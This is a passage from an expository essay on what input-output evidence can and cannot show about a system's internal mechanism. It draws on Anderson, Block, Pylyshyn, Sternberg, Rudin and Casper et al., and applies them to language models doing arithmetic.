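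Anderson did not conclude that theories of this kind are untestable. Many models make different predictions, and an observation that refutes one model also refutes all of its equivalents. Behaviour tests a representation and a process together, not the representation alone.

### A machine that looks up its conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses a lookup table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Block imagines a version of the Turing test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner for an hour. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in that time and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each further message from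 the judge, it repeats the search using the whole exchange so far, until the hour is over.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of the copier's skill. Similarly, if a chatbot service forwards sums to a calculator, its correct answers aren't evidence that the language model can do arithmetic.

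Even someone who doubts Block's verdict on intelligence can accept that the table and a thinking person could produce the same conversation by very different means. In a later essay, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block concedes that the machine is logically but not physically possible. A typist who presses five keys a second on a 50-key keyboard could produce any one of more than $10^{30{,}000}$ different strings in an hour. The physical impossibility doesn't affect an argument about the concept of intelligence, but it matters for the study of a real system, because an investigator can rule out any mechanism that wouldn't fit inside the system.

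### What size and structure rule out

A table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers would fit easily into a small language model. Each sum needs 11 bits, so the table takes about 1.1 megabytes, while a billion 16-bit weights take 2 gigabytes. For five-digit numbers, there are 8.1 billion pairs and each sum needs 18 bits, so the table takes 18 gigabytes. If a one-billion-parameter model reliably added random pairs of five-digit numbers without tools, it could not be using a complete table. Any compressed version that fit would have to exploit regularities of addition, and so would amount to some kind of rule.

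The number of steps is also limited. Llama-3.2-1B runs its 16 layers one after another, so it can do only a few dozen consecutive operations in a forward pass. It can't start at 193 and count up by one 374 times in a single pass, and it can't write all 374 intermediate totals in a 250-token reply.

A machine that can't run an algorithm directly may still be able to imitate it. Pylyshyn gives the example of a program that fetches an item from memory directly by its name. A machine that stores everything on one long tape can't run this program as written. It can imitate the program, but the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of stored items, whereas direct retrieval takes about the same number of steps however many items there are. The imitation gives the right outputs, but this difference in growth shows that it is a different process.

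These arguments require some knowledge of the system. For commercial models with undisclosed sizes and designs, an investigator can rule out much less.

### Timing, errors and other side effects

Some of Anderson's critics accepted that many mechanisms can produce the same outputs, but argued that behaviour includes more than the answer. Pylyshyn distinguishes the responses that a theory has to reproduce from secondary observations, such as reaction times, which are clues to how a system produced those responses. He calls two algorithms complexity-equivalent if their use of resources varies with the input in the same way. The absolute number of steps doesn't matter, since it depends on the machine.

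Three ways of adding whole numbers show how this works. The table gives a rough count of the main steps in each.

| Sum | Look up the answer | Add column by column | Count up by ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 + 374 | 1 | 3 | 374 |
| 193 + 974 | 1 | 3 | 974 |
| 1193 + 1374 | 1 | 4 | 1,374 |

An investigator who could measure the steps could tell these procedures apart with only a few sums, even if all the answers were right.

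Saul Sternberg used timing in this way in a 1966 experiment. As Buller describes it, people saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their reaction times increased steadily with the length of the list, which suggests that they scanned it. The digit's position in the list made no difference, so they apparently kept scanning after they had found it. Their answers alone couldn't have shown this, because a search that stops at the match gives the same answers as one that continues to the end. The timing isn't conclusive either, because other kinds of process can produce similar times. Anderson cites earlier work on the difficulty of distinguishing step-by-step from parallel processing.

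Errors and resource limits can also distinguish systems that would be equivalent if they worked perfectly. *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) argued that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The two adders described earlier illustrate this. If both store whole numbers in 32 bits, the adder that multiplies powers of two fails once a sum reaches 32, while the ordinary one works up to about 4.3 billion. Suppose instead that both have much larger memories but store each number with an error of up to 1%. On 500 + 400, the ordinary adder can be wrong by 9, while the other is wrong by at most 0.03 and can round its answer correctly. Anderson could always design an imitator with the same flaws, but he would have to add them arbitrarily, whereas in the original they follow from the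 representation.

### The same clues in a language model

Each kind of evidence has a rough counterpart in a language model.

| Evidence from people | Counterpart in a language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Number of tokens in the reply, including hidden reasoning | The model may write steps that it doesn't need |
| Mistakes | Wrong answers, compared digit by digit | Parser errors can look like model errors |
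| Reports of confidence | Token probabilities | Many services withhold them |
| Thinking aloud | Written reasoning | The stated steps may not be the real ones |
| Changes in goals or beliefs | Changes to the prompt | The wording can also affect the format of the reply |

Response time in seconds is a poor substitute for reaction time. A standard transformer does nearly the same computation in each forward pass for easy and hard sums, and the delay also depends on how busy the server is. Reply length is more useful, but it isn't a direct count of the necessary steps. In Dai and Fan's counting tests, for instance, the extra tokens typically brought no improvement. Token probabilities can reveal differences between systems that always print the same answer.

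A model's written reasoning has the same problems as reports from people who think aloud. Pylyshyn notes that people may rationalise after the fact and often leave out steps, so a missing step doesn't show that the process had no such step. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described doing column addition, but this didn't match the paths that Anthropic found inside the model.

Pylyshyn also proposed testing whether an operation belongs to the mind's fixed machinery by changing what a person believes or wants. If it does, its behaviour should not change in a systematic, rule-like way in response. He calls such an operation cognitively impenetrable. For a language model, an investigator could present the same sums as prices, as exam questions, or with a warning about carries. An error that disappears after the warning probably comes from a flexible procedure. An error that persists under every prompt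 could come from something more fixed, such as the way the tokenizer groups digits. This is only an analogy, since every word of a prompt passes through the same network as the numbers, and no clean boundary separates a model's beliefs from its machinery.

An investigator can also test how a system generalises from a few examples of a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did with planetary orbits. For arithmetic, the investigator could prompt the model with a few sums, labelled A if the answer ends in 5 and B if it doesn't, then check whether it gives 27 + 38 and 41 + 14 the same label. A model that computes the last digit separately might learn this rule from fewer examples than one that only retrieves whole sums.

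Answers, probabilities and reply lengths are all outputs. An investigator who records more kinds of output is studying a larger function. The additional measurements rule out some candidate mechanisms, but more than one can still compute that function.

### Whether the simplest account is the most likely

When several mechanisms fit the evidence, it is reasonable to choose the simplest if the aim is to predict new answers. A short rule that fits many observations is less likely to fit them by accident, and the next query can test it. The simplest mechanism can still be the wrong one, as it was for the computer that returned the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged.

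Simplicity is a much less reliable guide to mechanism. Sternberg's results suggest that people continue searching a list after they have found the answer, which is less efficient than stopping. Buller concludes that researchers should not assume that the brain uses only efficient procedures. The assumption is no safer for language models. The studies of addition described in the previous section found helices, parallel paths and groups of neurons with different periods, all of which take far longer to describe than $x_0 + x_1$. Training mainly rewards a network for predicting the right tokens, and does not directly favour procedures that are short when written in PySR's operators.

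Simplicity also depends on the available operations. Adding 10 to a number is one step for a processor with an addition circuit, but in a network that represents numbers as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, it leaves every position unchanged. Different standards of simplicity can lead to opposite conclusions. Anderson found that a theory with a single abstract code for everything people remember would be more economical, because one set of laws would cover all of it. Separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information would be more efficient, because each would suit different tasks, as arrays, strings and lists do in a programming language.

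A short formula is a good first guess about what a model will answer, but its shortness gives very little evidence about the steps the model takes.

### What an investigator can claim from queries alone

Black-box evidence supports several useful claims, provided that they concern the wrapped function and a stated set of inputs.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule is false | A repeatable reply that contradicts it, after a check of the parser | Which rule is right |
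| An input matters | Different answers to two queries that differ only in that input | How the input affects the answer |
| Behaviour changes at a certain point | Queries on both sides of the change, then closer to it | Why it changes there |
| A surrogate predicts the model over a stated range | Agreement on new inputs from that range | Other ranges, and the mechanism |

Input-output evidence is most conclusive when it refutes a proposed rule, but the rule has to be precise. When asked for 972 + 373, Llama answered 1445 instead of 1345. This refutes the claim that it always returns the correct sum, but not the claim that it adds column by column and sometimes makes mistakes. To test the second claim, an investigator would need to specify which mistakes to expect and how often they should occur in different kinds of sum.

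A single pair of queries can establish that part of the input affects the output. In the reconstructed counting data, the wrapper recorded 5 for the string 0010 and 3 for 0011, so the last digit affects the result for at least those strings. Evidence that a digit has no effect is much weaker, because changing it could make no difference in 100 pairs and still make one in the next.

Finding a sharp change takes few queries. If a model counts correctly up to some length between 1 and 1,000 and incorrectly beyond it, binary search finds that length in ten queries. If accuracy declines gradually, measuring it at each length takes many queries, and there may be no exact limit.

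Some conclusions about a system's internals follow from its outputs. Suppose a model correctly answers 400 to 145 + 255 and 399 to 145 + 254. The questions differ only in a units digit, but the hundreds digit of the answer changes. Information about the units must therefore have influenced the choice of the hundreds digit. The answers don't show whether the model represented that information as a carry, as part of an estimate of the whole sum, or in some other form.

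Two systems that give different answers under identical, repeatable conditions can't be strongly equivalent, because strong equivalence includes giving the same outputs. But systems can give the same answers without working the same way, which is why Wang and colleagues treat their rock-paper-scissors programs only as hypotheses.

### What access to the internals adds

These limits are a practical problem for safety auditors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect a model's weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune it. They also recommend access to information outside the model, such as documentation and details of its training data.

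Their case involves both gaps described above. Gradients help with the gap between queries and the whole function. They show how small changes to the input or internal state would affect the output, so they can guide a search for rare failures that random queries would probably miss. Reading and changing activations helps with the gap between the function and the mechanism. A formula from symbolic distillation can help an audit by predicting ordinary behaviour over a stated range, but it gives no assurance about inputs outside that range, which may include the most important ones.

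Access to the internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search systematically for every explanation that met common standards in interpretability research. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm could also match the network's internal states when the researchers tested the match by intervening on those states.

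Part of the difficulty is deciding when two descriptions are really different. Many networks use neurons that output $\max(0, x)$. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving those that lead out leaves its contribution unchanged, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, 2x) = \max(0, x)$. The neuron's activations double, just as the numbers inside Anderson's imitating system differ from the original's, but few people would call this a new mechanism. Other differences are harder to dismiss. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can often recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, in which case it can't show which one the network uses.

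Internal evidence still supports stronger claims about mechanism than input-output evidence does, because patching activations can rule out an explanation even if it correctly predicts the answer to every query. Claims based on internal evidence must also specify their level of detail and the tests that the explanation had to pass.

### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model were completely faithful, the original would be unnecessary. If it isn't, it is wrong about the original for some inputs. For example, a simpler model that agrees with a credit-scoring model 90% of the time misstates that model's result for one applicant in ten. Even when the two agree, the simpler model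 may be using different information.

Rudin proposes instead building a model from the start that people can understand. She argues that for many problems with well-structured data, such a model can be as accurate as an opaque one. Where that is true, her case is very strong. A rejected applicant needs the actual reason for the decision, and even perfect agreement between two models' outputs doesn't establish that they produce those outputs for the same reasons.

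The objection has less force when the surrogate is meant to describe a system's behaviour rather than justify its decisions. A calculator adds numbers better than a formula fitted to Llama, but someone who has to rely on a language model may want to know which sums it gets wrong, whether an update has changed its errors, or how long a list it can count. A surrogate that passes tests on new inputs can answer such questions without identifying the mechanism. Rudin's preferred solution, replacing the black box with a readable model, is not yet available for general conversation because no readable model has comparable ability.

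Rudin's dilemma still helps clarify what a surrogate is for. If a formula reproduces one component of a network closely enough, an engineer can replace the component with it, and its readability is an added benefit. If the formula is only approximate, its value depends on whether the investigator can say where it fails. Tan and colleagues' addition formula comes with no held-out test to show where it fails, so it doesn't meet that standard.
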